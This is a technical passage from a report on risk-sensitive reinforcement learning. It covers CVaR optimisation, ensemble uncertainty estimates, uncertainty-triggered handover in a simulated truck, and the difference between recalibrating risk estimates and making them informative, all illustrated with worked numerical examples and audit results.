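The QR-SRM method in *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) tracks the total reward so far and the current discount factor. It can maximise weighted mixtures of CVaR at several levels, for example to balance the average return against the worst 5%. It alternates between learning the best policy under a fixed rule for scoring returns and updating that rule from the return distribution predicted at the start of the episode.

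With exact updates, the first step converges at a known rate. For CVaR at α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, about 760 rounds bring the policy's score to within 1% of the largest possible return. But the second step relies on the head's own prediction of the starting distribution, and if that is wrong, the agent can end up maximising the wrong objective. The proof shows that alternating the steps never makes the objective worse, but not that it finds the best policy.

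*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids getting stuck in this way. The method finds the best actions for every possible starting threshold, then picks the threshold that gives the highest CVaR. In Lim and Malik's example, it would choose a threshold of 1, which can give 0.55, over a threshold of 0.05, which can give only 0.05.

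Muni and colleagues test the method on a simulated robot that loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. The robot entered fewer craters as α fell, and switched to a longer, safer route at an α between about 0.5 and 0.6. At low α, its CVaR over 10,000 runs per policy was better than that of a policy that ignored risk. A version that learned by trial and error closely matched one that was given the environment's rules, except near the switch between routes.

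This is also the clearest case where training for risk comes with a guarantee about the estimate. The method has to round the running total to a grid. If the rules of the environment are known, and the method always rounds down and solves the resulting problem exactly, the CVaR it calculates can't be higher than the true CVaR of its policy. But the estimate can be far too low. With penalties of up to 10 per step, a γ of 0.99 and a grid spacing of 0.2, the bound at α = 0.05 allows an error of 396 when the worst possible return is −1,000. The guarantee also applies only to small environments with a separate table entry for each state, not to a neural network that approximates those entries.

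A popular alternative updates the risk level during the episode instead of tracking rewards, much as 0.2 became 0.67 in the example above. Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that this calculation can overstate a policy's true static CVaR, even when every probability is known exactly. The error arises when no assignment of risk levels to later states satisfies all the conditions for a correct answer. They also construct a problem where no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level that matters.

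For an agent trained by any of these methods, an engineer can check the predicted CVaR at the start of an episode without restart rollouts, by running the finished policy 1,000 times from the start and comparing the average of the 50 worst returns with the prediction. This tests whether the policy is as safe overall as predicted, but not whether a warning halfway through an episode was accurate or whether an action the agent rejected was more dangerous than the one it chose. Checking those claims still requires a state-by-state audit, and Prasad's audit did not include agents that track past rewards.

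## Does combining several models help?

Combining several models can help an agent recognise situations it hasn't trained for, but there is much less evidence that it makes the agent's warnings about outcomes that depend on chance reliable.

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and often from different samples of the data. Averaging the members' return distributions should cancel errors that only one member makes. This looks like a promising way to correct false risk estimates, since most of them differ from one training run to the next. Disagreement among the members can also reveal unfamiliar situations, because networks with different starting weights can give different answers where the data don't determine one.

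### Separating chance from lack of knowledge

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an ensemble to split predicted uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the $i$-th quantile that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts for an action. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i(\theta)]\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta[y_i(\theta)]\big].$$

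The aleatoric part is the variance of the quantiles after each is averaged over the members. The epistemic part is the variance of each quantile across the members, averaged over the quantiles. The two add up to the total variance of all the predicted values.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and they predict these quantiles for the same action:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Summary |
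|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Variance 5 |
| Network B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Variance 0 |
| Average of A and B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Variance 1.25 (aleatoric) |
| Variance across A and B | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | Average 1.25 (epistemic) |

The two networks' own variances average 2.5. Half of that is aleatoric, and the other half is disagreement between the networks, which someone looking at only one network would mistake for chance.

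The overstatement comes from disagreement about the shape of the distribution. If B predicted 5, 7, 9 and 11, it would match A's prediction shifted up by 3. Both predictions and their average would then have a variance of 5. Clements and colleagues prove that a single network overstates the aleatoric part on average whenever the networks disagree about more than a shift like this.

The formulas assume an average over every network that fits the data reasonably well. An average of only two still contains some of each network's individual errors, so Clements and colleagues estimate the aleatoric part by the covariance of the two networks' quantiles, which includes spread only to the extent that both networks predict it. In the example the covariance is 0, so the whole 2.5 counts as disagreement. This estimate is right on average over many pairs of networks, but it can be far off for any one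 pair.

The method was tested in a small grid with a cliff. A path along the edge returns 4.8 on average but carries a 5% chance that wind knocks the agent off, while a safe path always returns 4. Two cautious agents subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty from each action's value. Over 30 training runs, the agent that estimated this uncertainty from a single network's spread took longer to find the safe path and fell more often than the agent that estimated it from the covariance.

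### What averaging can and can't cancel

Averaging doesn't remove a false spread that every member predicts. Suppose the true return is certain to be 5, and each member predicts some spread around 5. If each member's quantiles are in order, its lowest is below 5 and its highest is above 5, so the average lowest quantile is also below 5 and the average highest is above it. The ensemble's spread is as wide as the average member's, and it counts as chance under the formulas.

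A false trade-off between two actions is easier to cancel. Suppose braking and accelerating both always return 5. One network predicts quantiles of 5 and 5 for braking but 3 and 7 for accelerating, and another predicts the reverse. Each network's predictions have an excess gap of 2. The averaged quantiles are 4 and 6 for both actions, so the gap disappears, although the ensemble still predicts risk that doesn't exist.

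Prasad tested this kind of averaging with ensembles of five QR-DQN networks that shared their training data, using three random seeds per game. The last row of the table repeats the results for the ordinary QR-DQN agents described earlier.

| | *Breakout* | *Seaquest* | *Asterix* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims refuted, single member | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Flagged claims refuted, average of five | 81% | 98% | 57% |
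| Claims confirmed, average of five | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured gaps, average of five | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| Flagged claims refuted, ordinary agents | 84% | 84% | 66% |

Compared with using a single member, averaging clearly lowered the refutation rate in *Asterix*, lowered it somewhat in *Breakout* and barely changed it in *Seaquest*. But this comparison makes averaging look more helpful than it was, because the single members did worse than the ordinary agents, for reasons that aren't clear. The ensembles did slightly better than the ordinary agents in *Asterix*, about as well in *Breakout* and worse in *Seaquest*.

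A lower refutation rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the claims are truer. Averaging five independent errors cuts their typical size to about 45%. For three of the ordinary *Breakout* agents, the strongest claims averaged 0.18, and 45% of that is 0.08, barely above the typical noise limit of 0.07. Many claims of that size would be undecided, even if all of them were false. The correlations suggest that something like this happened, since chance alone would match or exceed the size of even the highest, 0.14 over 147 states, about 9% of the time.

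The eight confirmed claims in *Breakout* are more encouraging. They suggest that the game contains some real trade-offs, at least for an agent that plays the way these ensembles do. But eight is also the smallest number above zero that the audit can confirm among 147 states, by the same arithmetic that gave a minimum of 13 for 245 states. The other two games, where the audit confirmed none, could therefore still contain a few real trade-offs.

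This experiment tests only averaging, and Prasad doesn't report whether a claim is more likely to be true when all five members make it. The separately trained agents provide some indirect evidence. The correlation between the median of their predictions for each state and the measured gap was always between −0.07 and 0.07. Requiring agreement would probably remove many false claims, but these results give no reason to expect the remaining claims to be true.

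### Stopping a truck when the networks disagree

Hoel and colleagues' Ensemble Quantile Networks agent uses disagreement among ten IQNs to decide when to hand over control. Each IQN's prediction is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed part with random weights. Training adjusts the trainable part to compensate for the random part wherever there is data. In unfamiliar situations the random part is not compensated for, so the ten predictions differ.

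At each step, the trained agent applies the following rule.

1. It averages the ten networks' quantiles for the chosen action and computes the variance of the averaged quantiles. This measures chance, as in Clements and colleagues' formula.
2. It computes the mean return that each network predicts for the action and takes the variance of the ten means. This measures lack of knowledge.
3. If both variances are below fixed limits, it takes the action with the highest average return. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

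The second measure does not detect disagreement about shape. Networks A and B in the earlier example both have a mean of 5, so it would treat them as agreeing perfectly.

Hoel and colleagues tested the agent in simulation, as the driver of a 12-metre truck that has to cross an intersection with an obstructed view. The truck starts 200 metres away and must yield to cars that appear from both sides, about one every two seconds. The agent can't see which cars will turn off before they reach its path. The cars don't brake for the truck, so mistakes lead to more collisions than they would in normal traffic. The backup policy stops the truck before the intersection if there is still room to brake. If not, it does what the agent recommends, because stopping in the middle of the intersection would be more dangerous.

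They trained five agents of each type and tested each one on the same 1,000 episodes. The limits in the table are standard deviations, on a scale where a successful crossing scores 10 and a collision scores −10.

| Networks | Limit on spread | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 1 | 2.0 | – | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
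| 10 | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 10 | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 10 | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Using ten networks cut collisions by about half even without a backup policy, probably because their averaged predictions led to better choices. But it didn't improve the warnings based on predicted spread. With a limit of 2.0, the single network had a 0.2% collision rate and took 39.2 seconds to cross. The ensemble took 47.2 seconds to cross when its collision rate was down to 0.3%.

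The limit on disagreement was more useful. It eliminated the last 0.3% of collisions and added only 1.7 seconds to the crossing, while a stricter limit on spread also eliminated them but added 24 seconds. That 0.3% is about 15 collisions across the five agents, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. Hoel and colleagues also tried several limits on the same test episodes, so their results don't show how well an engineer could choose the limits in advance.

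Hoel and colleagues also tested the agent in faster traffic than it had seen in training. The cars' maximum desired speed was 15 metres per second during training, and the researchers gradually raised it to 25. They started the truck close to the intersection with a clear view, so that chance mattered less. Collisions did not increase with the speed of the cars if the limit on disagreement was strict enough.

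They ran the same test with ten networks that predict only average returns. Without a limit, collisions rose considerably as the cars got faster. A strict limit reduced collisions to almost zero, but the truck more often failed to cross before time ran out. In one episode, the limit made the agent stop when it would otherwise have driven into the path of a car approaching at 23 metres per second.

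A low collision rate doesn't prove that the networks recognised the danger, because a truck that always waits also has no collisions. The short delay in ordinary traffic is better evidence, since it suggests that disagreement between the networks doesn't stop the truck everywhere. Detecting fast cars also required enough networks and a large enough random part, although neither made much difference in ordinary traffic. Training the ten networks took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 24 for a single IQN.

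### A cheaper substitute for an ensemble

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, replace the ensemble with a single learner and a fixed random network. Let $g(s,a)$ be the random network's output for state $s$ and action $a$. The learner trains on an artificial reward,

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy would take there. By Bellman's equation, the correct value for this reward is $g(s,a)$ itself. The learner can therefore reproduce $g$ if the data cover everything the policy would go on to do. If the policy leaves the data three steps later, the learner has nothing to correct its guess at that point, and the error carries back to the present state. The squared difference between the learner and $g$ is the measure of uncertainty.

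Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half of this squared difference equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble. They tested real networks on a task where an agent has to find a door of a given colour. The training data came from an expert that failed systematically in some cases, such as doors on the north wall. Before each attempt, the agent could reject the colours it was most uncertain about and then had to find one of the remaining doors. The table gives the average return on the smallest and largest grids.

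| How the agent rejects tasks | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| By the novelty of the starting situation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| By the disagreement of 3 networks | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| By the disagreement of 15 networks | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| By the disagreement of 35 networks | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| By the new measure | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The new measure did about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks. An ensemble of three did much worse, which is a concern for anyone who uses only a few networks to save computing time. Rejecting tasks by simple novelty was worse than rejecting them at random, though a modified version of the novelty method reached 10.41 and 5.64. A poor uncertainty measure can evidently do harm here, as risk advice did in *Seaquest*.

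This is good evidence, but it covers only one family of tasks and only uncertainty about the average return. The measure can indicate that an agent doesn't know what will happen, but not how bad an unlucky outcome would be. Even a perfect substitute for an ensemble would miss whatever the ensemble misses.

### Gaps in the data

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show that an ensemble can underestimate uncertainty where it has no data. They trained ten networks to fit a curve from points in separate clusters, and the networks agreed closely in the gaps between clusters. Adding fixed random networks, as Hoel and colleagues do, didn't solve the problem. Those random functions were close to straight lines, so the data on both sides of a gap largely determined the predictions inside it. With random functions made of cosine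 waves, which vary more, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

A driving agent trained on slow and fast traffic might have this problem at medium speeds. Hoel and colleagues' test wouldn't reveal it, because the new speeds were all above the training range.

The random part $g$ also adds noise when networks learn from their own predictions, because the trainable part then has to fit the reward plus $\gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a)$. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid this by training separate networks for the reward and for the uncertainty. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, this made the uncertainty estimates better at distinguishing unfamiliar states from familiar ones, and they matched the actual errors in the predicted values more closely.

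Diaz-Bone and colleagues built the method for exploration, where an agent seeks out states it is uncertain about. It reached more new states than the alternatives in two environments and matched the best of them in a third. False confidence could make a driving agent crash, whereas false uncertainty only slows an exploring agent down. The researchers didn't test the method as a safety signal, and they don't guarantee that its uncertainty estimates are the right size.

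### Why all the members can be wrong together

Disagreement reveals an error only if the members don't all make it, and one reason they might all make it is that they share training data. Suppose a gamble pays off half the time, but by luck paid off in eight of the ten attempts in the training data. Every member will learn that it pays off about 80% of the time. Giving each member a random half of the data produces some disagreement, but the halves still come from the same lucky sample.

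Shared training targets have a similar effect. Clements and colleagues measure uncertainty with two networks that both learn from a third network's targets. If the third network is wrong about the next state, both can learn the same wrong value. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures uncertainty about this one-step target, not about the total return.

Networks with the same architecture also tend to generalise in the same way, so they may all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case, in which the members start with identical weights and their disagreement is zero however large their error is. The same can happen less obviously when the architecture or learning rule leads different networks to the same answer.

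Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the training target $\Theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\theta}\big[(\Theta - y_i(\theta))^2\big] = \big(\Theta - \mathbb{E}_{i,\theta}[y_i(\theta)]\big)^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} + \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

If every member predicts a return of 7 with certainty and the target is 5, both variances are zero, but the new term is (7 − 5)² = 4. The method adds this term to the epistemic uncertainty and uses the result to choose which past experiences a ten-member ensemble learns from again. Across 57 Atari games, this agent had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that chose experiences by the size of its prediction errors.

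The extra term can't reveal every shared error, because the target still includes the networks' own prediction for the next state. If that prediction is also 2 too high and γ is close to 1, the target is nearly 7 and the error almost disappears from the formula. The agent also can't use this term to identify a risky action before taking it, because computing the target requires the reward and the next state.

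## What is the difference between recalibrating an estimate and making it informative?

Recalibrating an estimate corrects its scale, while making it informative means making it separate dangerous cases from safe ones. A thermometer that always reads 10 degrees too high is informative but miscalibrated, and subtracting 10 corrects it. If the thermometer is stuck at one reading, no correction will make it show which days are cold.

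A probability forecast is calibrated if the event happens as often as predicted. Of all the episodes with a forecast 30% chance of failure, for example, 30% should fail. Likewise, a predicted excess gap is calibrated if it matches the average measured gap in states with that prediction.

### Three forecasters

Suppose an agent drives 100 episodes, and 20 of them end in failure. Before each episode, three forecasters give a probability of failure.

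- A always says 0.2.
- B says 0.9 for 25 episodes, of which 15 fail, and 0.5 for the other 75, of which 5 fail.
- C also says 0.9 for 25 episodes and 0.5 for 75, but 5 of its 25 fail and 15 of its 75.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a failure counts as 1, a success counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A is off by 0.8 in 20 episodes and by 0.2 in 80, which gives a score of 0.16. B has a worse score, 0.27, but 60% of the episodes with its highest risk estimates fail, compared with 7% of the others. A gives every episode the same estimate, so it can't be used to tell which episodes are riskier.

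AUROC measures this ability to separate cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. The 20 failures and 80 successes form 1,600 pairs. B ranks 1,050 of them correctly and ties on 500, so its AUROC is 1,300/1,600, or 0.81. A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The Brier score mixes the two qualities, but a little algebra separates them. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) groups the cases that get the same forecast and gives a split equivalent to

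$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k\,(f_k-o_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\,o_k(1-o_k),$$

where $w_k$ is group $k$'s share of all cases, $f_k$ is its forecast, and $o_k$ is the share of its cases in which the event happens. The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, which is small when the event nearly always or nearly never happens within each group.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score after recalibration |
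|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.163 | 0.107 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.350 | 0.50 | 0.160 |

Recalibration replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of the outcome when that forecast was given. B's 0.9 becomes 0.6 and its 0.5 becomes 0.067. This removes the calibration error but leaves the refinement error and the AUROC unchanged. B now beats A easily. Both of C's forecasts become 0.2, which makes C identical to A.

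B and C make the same forecasts equally often, so they can be told apart only by looking at outcomes. *Calibeating* (2022) describes the refinement error as the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the forecasts can reach. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, adds that a relabelling can raise the refinement error by giving two different groups the same label.

The refinement error does not depend on the direction of the forecasts, though. If B had swapped its two forecasts, its refinement error would still be 0.107, but its AUROC would drop to 0.19. The swapped forecasts would still be informative because one could reverse them.

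### How recalibration works

An engineer fits the correction on one set of recorded outcomes and tests it on another. Most methods fit a simple function that takes the old forecast and returns a new one.

Temperature scaling learns a single number, the temperature $T$, and for a two-way forecast it divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$. A forecast of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and $T=2$ takes the square root of those odds, giving 3 to 1, or 0.75. This moves every overconfident forecast towards 0.5. But a forecast of exactly 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling can't correct B's forecast of 0.5, which should be 0.067. Platt scaling, an older method, can also shift all the log-odds up or down by the same amount, so it can fit both of B's corrections exactly.

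Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting function that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 episodes a failure forecast of 0.2, another 10 a forecast of 0.5, and another 10 a forecast of 0.8, and 1, 4 and 2 of them fail. Isotonic regression changes the 0.2 forecast to 0.1. It changes both the 0.5 and 0.8 forecasts to 0.3, the failure rate of those two groups combined, because the group with the higher forecast failed less often.

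1. The method starts from the observed frequencies, which are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2.
2. The third group has a higher forecast than the second but a lower frequency, which breaks the order.
3. The method merges these two groups and gives both their joint frequency, 6 out of 20.
4. The new forecasts are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3.

An order-preserving function like this can merge cases, but it can't rank a case above one that had a higher forecast. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) separates two losses that remain even after the best such correction: the differences between cases that the original score already hid, and the differences that merging removes. If a forecaster consistently ranks cases backwards, isotonic regression gives every case the same forecast, the overall average.

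Histogram binning, which resets each range of forecasts to its own observed frequency, can reverse the order of groups. In the example, it would keep the observed frequencies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. But like any function of the forecast, it can't separate two episodes with the same forecast.

Temperature scaling can slightly reorder cases by confidence when there are more than two possible answers, because the confidence in the top answer then depends on the scores of all the others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that this sometimes slightly improves AUROC.

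### Can recalibration change the risk advice?

A head's risk advice comes from comparing the predicted CVaR of two actions. Applying the same strictly increasing function to both numbers doesn't change which is larger, so the advice stays the same. Recalibrating CVaR this way could not have improved the QR-DQN advice in *Seaquest*, which was right in 34% of decidable states. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves the same point for scores used to pick the best of several language-model answers.

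Rescaling the predicted spread, by contrast, can change the advice, because CVaR depends on both the mean and the spread. Suppose a head predicts returns of 4 or 6 for one action and 2 or 10 for another, each with equal chance. At α = 0.5, the CVaRs are 4 and 2, so the advice is to take the first action. If an engineer finds that the spreads are five times too wide and shrinks them without changing the means, the predictions become 4.8 or 5.2 for the first action and 5.2 or 6.8 for the second, which now has the higher CVaR.

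If the spreads shrink to zero, the advice becomes the mean-greedy choice, which did better than the QR-DQN advice in *Seaquest* and much worse in *Breakout*. Prasad didn't test rescaling the spreads, but these results imply that it would have helped in one game and hurt in the other, and an engineer would have needed the rollouts to know which.

### Thresholds still need calibration

Ranking isn't enough for someone who sets an alarm. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, give the example of a medical diagnosis, where a 30% chance of disease calls for different treatment from a 1% chance. A doctor who knew only that one patient was at higher risk than another wouldn't know whether to treat either of them.

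The three forecasters show how much this can matter. Suppose handing control to a backup policy carries a penalty of 1 and always prevents failure, while a failure carries a penalty of 4. Handing over then has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of failure is above 0.25.

| Forecasts | Handovers | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| B, before recalibration | 100 | 0 | 100 |
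| B, after recalibration | 25 | 5 | 45 |
| C, before recalibration | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C, after recalibration | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Before recalibration, B does worse than A even though its forecasts are much more informative, because both of them are above 0.25 and so it hands over every time. Recalibration cuts B's loss by more than half. It also helps C a little by removing its false alarms, but C can then do no better than A.

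An engineer could reach the same cost of 45 without recalibrating, by handing over only when B's original forecast is above 0.7. More generally, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that every threshold on an order-preserving recalibrated score matches some threshold on the original score. Both methods need recorded outcomes, either to recalibrate the score or to find the right threshold on the original. But after recalibrating, the engineer can calculate the threshold from the costs and doesn't have to search for a new one when the costs change.

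### More informative for whom?

A single score such as AUROC can't always show which of two forecasters is more useful. A fourth forecaster, D, gives a 0.47 chance of failure for 43 episodes, of which 20 fail, and 0 for the other 57, of which none fail. D is calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.107, the same as that of the recalibrated B.

When each failure adds a loss of 4, D hands over 43 times and has no failures, so its total loss is 43, slightly better than B's 45. When each failure adds a loss of only 2, handing over is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 0.5. D never forecasts a chance that high, so it never hands over, and its 20 failures give it a total loss of 40, the same as A's. B still hands over 25 times and has a total loss of 35. D is better than B at finding episodes that are certainly safe, but worse at finding those that will probably fail.

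In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) applies his ordering to calibrated forecasts. One set of forecasts is more informative than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of it, which means that it could be made by splitting each forecast in the other set into higher and lower ones with the same average. The recalibrated B splits A's 0.2 into 0.6 and 0.067, so nobody should prefer A, however bad each kind of error is for them. Neither B nor D is a spread of the other, because B's forecasts go higher and D's go lower.

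Recalibrating both sets of estimates before comparing them removes any difference that is only a matter of scale. The same study used this method to test what 300 novices had learned from watching an AI model classify images of blood cells. Among novices who saw the model's original, overly cautious probabilities, calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. But after recalibration, their judgments were hardly more informative than they had been before watching the model, and the gain was no larger than for novices who had seen only yes-or-no answers. They had apparently learned to be less certain in general without learning which cells were hard to classify. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because the comparison of informativeness was exploratory and relied on reading a graph.

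### Recalibrating the audited heads

Prasad used recalibration to diagnose the false claims in the MinAtar games. If they were a problem of scale, as with B, recalibration should make them true. If the heads were like C, it should flatten their estimates.

Prasad randomly split the audited states of the QR-DQN heads into two parts. On one part, Prasad used isotonic regression to fit the best order-preserving function from predicted to measured excess gaps, then applied that function to the other part, repeating this for 200 random splits. The table gives the results for the states not used for fitting. "Size kept" compares the flagged claims after recalibration with those before.

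| Environment | Flagged claims refuted, before | Flagged claims refuted, after | Size kept | Real trade-offs still claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 82% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| *Seaquest* | 82% | 37% | 18% | 0% |
| *Asterix* | 65% | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| RISKYGRID | 0% | 0% | 134% | 99% |
| RISKYGRID, faint gambles | 0% | 6% | 211% | 98% |

Recalibration worked as intended in the two corridors with known gambles. The heads trained on faint gambles had predicted gaps less than half as large as the real ones, and recalibration roughly doubled those predictions. Their correlation with the measured gaps stayed at about 0.9 in both corridors because these heads, like B, already had the order right and only needed rescaling.

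In the three games, recalibration lowered the refutation rate by shrinking the strongest claims to between 12 and 22% of their original size. The claims still had almost no correlation with the measured gaps. Some were still refuted because the correction gives all states with similar predictions the same new value, which is too high for some of them. In *Breakout*, a fifth of the flagged states were doomed, which makes any positive claim about them false. These states could account for most of the remaining 23% refutation rate.

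Prasad concludes that the heads are uninformative and not just miscalibrated, and the evidence supports this for the excess gap in these games. An operator who recalibrated the heads would see almost no risk claims, which is better than seeing false ones, as it was for C.

But the test can't answer the objection that the games may contain hardly any real trade-offs, although Prasad also offers it for that purpose. Suppose every episode in the earlier example had the same 20% chance of failure. No forecaster could then be more informative than A, and with enough data, recalibration would make any forecaster's estimates match A's, even if that forecaster would have been excellent on a road where the risk varied. The 0% in the last column has the same weakness, because the audit had found almost no real trade-offs in these games for a head's estimates to indicate.

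Calling the whole head "uninformative" is also too broad, because the test uses only one number from each prediction, the excess gap. In *Breakout*, ranking actions by the QR-DQN heads' CVaR picked the safer action in 81% of decidable flagged states, so some part of their output contains information about danger.

### Can the shape of a prediction give it away?

Most systems can't replay a situation thousands of times, so a detector that recognised false claims without rollouts would be useful. Prasad tried to build one from 13 features of each prediction, such as the spread of each action's returns, their skew, and how often the two distributions cross. Prasad trained a simple statistical model to predict from these features whether the audit would refute a claim, then tested it on games or random seeds left out of its training.

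The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on new games and 0.92 on new seeds, but using only the size of the claim gave 0.92 on both. Small claims are nearly impossible to refute, so size predicts the audit's verdict almost automatically.

A more demanding test compares only large claims. Among the flagged claims, Prasad checked whether disagreement with the four other agents trained on the same game could identify the refuted ones. The AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. This fits the earlier finding that other agents rarely repeat a flagged claim, whether or not the audit refutes it.

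False claims may still be recognisable despite these failures. A useful detector would have to separate true from false claims of the same size, but Prasad points out that the games contain essentially no large true claims to learn from. Someone would need to repeat the test in a game with both true and false large claims.

### Training the heads on measured returns

The networks are flexible enough to get much closer to the true return distributions than they normally do. Prasad gave nine trained QR-DQN heads extra training on the measured returns from about 24 states each, and the average distance from the truth in those states fell from 2.11 to 0.45.

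Even in the states used for this training, however, the share of refuted claims fell only from 36% to 30%, and in other states it rose. The remaining error of 0.45 is small compared with 2.11 but more than six times the typical noise limit of 0.07. That is large enough to create a false trade-off unless the errors for the two actions happen to match. The training also rewarded the head for getting each action's distribution right, while the excess gap depends on a small difference between two of these distributions. Two dozen states are too few for the network to learn that difference in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of training on thousands.

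### Where new information can come from

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide a forecaster's total error into three parts. The first is miscalibration, which is the only part that recalibration removes. The second comes from information that the inputs contain but the score has lost, and reducing it requires a different score. The third is uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses the inputs perfectly, and only better inputs or data can reduce it.

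In one example, half of all cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half have a 10% chance, and an input shows which half a case belongs to. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from ignoring the input, and the other 0.09 would remain even if the forecaster gave the correct probability for each case.

Suppose that 15 of the 75 episodes given B's lower forecast took place on wet roads, and that these included all five failures in that group. A new forecaster that also uses road conditions could assign 0.6 to the other 25 episodes, 0.33 to the 15 wet ones and 0 to the remaining 60. The Brier score would fall from 0.107 to 0.093 and the AUROC would rise from 0.81 to 0.91. Changing the values of B's two forecasts could not achieve this, because B gives the wet and dry episodes in the group of 75 the same forecast.

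Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, turned this idea into a recalibration method. It sets each prediction's confidence to the accuracy of cases with similar confidence and similar image features. They found that ordinary calibration can hide large errors that cancel out. In one group of ImageNet photographs whose predictions had similar confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.006, but it was 0.041 when measured among photographs that also looked alike. In a simulated task where a system could fall back on a safe action when unsure, the system chose when to do so more accurately with their method than with the usual ones. This kind of recalibration can make an estimate more informative because it uses the inputs as well as the old estimate.

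Zollo and colleagues use the extra inputs to decide which predictions to reject. Their method, selective recalibration, learns this rejection rule together with a simple rescaling for the remaining predictions. They prove that neither part is enough by itself for an artificial problem with a group of outliers for which the classifier's score is backwards. No single rescaling temperature is right for both the outliers and the other cases. Rejecting the outliers alone leaves the remaining scores on the wrong scale, but also rescaling those scores removes the calibration error completely.

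They also tested the method on two image tasks where the test images differed from those used to fit it. In the first, a model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and in the second, it classifies distorted photographs. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The results with rejection are averaged over acceptance rates from 50% to 100%.

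| Method | Cells, calibration error | Cells, accuracy | Photographs, calibration error | Photographs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.308 | 27% | 0.071 | 44% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 27% | 0.041 | 44% |
| Temperature scaling, rejecting the least confident | 0.071 | 35% | 0.048 | 55% |
| Selective recalibration | 0.039 | 22% | 0.026 | 50% |

Selective recalibration had the lowest calibration error in both tasks, but on the cell task it was less accurate than doing nothing. It tended to reject the more confident predictions, which were also more often right. Rejecting the least confident predictions gave the best accuracy but worse calibration than temperature scaling alone. Even with the same extra inputs, the result depends on whether the system learns to calibrate its probabilities or to avoid mistakes. A rule that rejects safe cases because their risk is hard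 to state accurately would be counterproductive for an agent that should hand over control before a failure.

The training target can matter as much as the inputs. A head trained on returns has to predict everything that affects the return, including differences unrelated to danger. A predictor trained on recorded failures learns directly which situations precede them. Recalibration uses the same kind of records, but to adjust an existing risk estimate rather than train a new one. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot's certainty about its individual movements can't replace such records, since the robot may be unsure whether to open or close an empty gripper when either would be fine.

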